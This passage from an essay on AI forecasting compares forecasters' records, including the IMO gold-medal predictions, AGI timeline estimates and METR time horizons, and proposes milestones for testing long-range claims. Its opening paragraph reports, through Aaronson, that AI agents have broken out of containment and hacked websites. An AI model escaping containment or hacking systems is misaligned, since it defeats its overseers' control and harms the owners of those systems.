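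By September 2026 Aaronson had gone further, writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He recalled that twenty years earlier even conservative computer scientists would have said to start worrying when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and he criticises colleagues who respond by choosing a new condition.

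Most of the claims in the 2008 essay are still unresolved, however. Aaronson was also sceptical of molecular robots, uploaded minds and eternal life, and none of these has arrived. As with Kurzweil's predictions, the surprises came in software. A scorer should mark Aaronson badly wrong on AI without marking him wrong on the rest.

Professional forecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Specialists in AI put it at 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, put it at 2.3 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The Brier scores are 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the 0.25 for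 answering 50 per cent. This is only one question, but it shows that forecasters with a good record in other subjects can still make a large error about AI.

Even people who know this history have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra made forecasts for the end of the year. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Ge and his co-authors made a similar mistake when they fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons.

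Enthusiasts have continued to predict too much too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Forecasts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks in recent years, but they have often overestimated how quickly it would affect a whole profession.

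### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts are decades apart, partly because they refer to different milestones. The table gives four central dates.

| Forecaster, in 2026 | Milestone | Central date | Middle half of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | mid-2028 | not given |
| Scott Alexander | Artificial general intelligence | 2034 | 2027 to 2045 |
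| Superforecasters | AI outperforms nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job | 2047 | not given |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

Kokotajlo's date is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives his in *My AI Opinions*. The other two are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May. Both the institute's dates assume the milestone arrives this century. The superforecasters gave that an 80 per cent chance, and the experts' figure was similar. Without the assumption, the experts' central date moves to the late 2050s.

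Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is therefore early by most of these standards, but not absurd. Alexander's figures imply about a one-in-three chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The expert panel's figures imply a much smaller chance of reaching its own milestone by that date, but that milestone is far more demanding than a Turing test.

Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR's horizon for 50 per cent success had reached about 40 hours by November. Horizons for 80 per cent success are several times shorter. Even if the 80 per cent horizon were only a tenth as long, or four hours, it would reach eight hours by about March 2027 if the current doubling time of 3.6 months held,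 which is earlier than any group's median forecast.

Forecasters have also changed their minds in step with recent news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of well-known forecasters, only one of whom moved to an earlier date in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, Kokotajlo by more than a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from his group, reports a further small shift in August. Forecasts should change when the evidence does, but a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. When a whole group moves later in one year and earlier in the next, its current average should carry a wide margin of error.

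### From years to centuries

No forecast scored in this way reaches nearly as far ahead as a Matrioshka brain. Readers have been able to check Kurzweil's book for 27 years, but they can't check his statements about 2099 for another 73. The 1960 forecast of infinite population took 66 years to reach its date, and it is one of very few long-range forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong on a particular day.

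Kurzweil's score fell from 42 per cent at ten years to about a quarter at twenty. Different judges rated different statements, so extrapolating from these two scores to a century would be a mistake. It matters more that he did best on software and worst on hardware and biology, because a computer around a star needs mines, launchers and factories in space. His successes with software are therefore weak evidence that anyone will build one on his schedule.

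The sceptics' failed forecasts about AI also tell us little about when star-sized computers might be built. Aaronson's error shows that "centuries or millennia" can be a rash guess even though it sounds cautious, but other estimates of centuries could still be right. Researchers improved AI quickly by training larger networks and testing the results within months, whereas nobody can yet run repeated experiments in dismantling planets.

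Short-term forecasts can still help test a forecast of the distant future if its advocates say what should happen along the way. Someone who expects self-copying factories in space could predict when a factory on Earth will first make most of its own parts, or when a machine will make a working solar cell on the Moon. Suppose the enthusiast gives each such step an 80 per cent chance of happening on time and the sceptic gives it 40 per cent. Each step that happens on time doubles the odds that the enthusiast is right, and each one that doesn't divides them by three. After three successes, a person who began by thinking the sceptic four times as likely to be right as the enthusiast should think the enthusiast twice as likely to be right as the sceptic.
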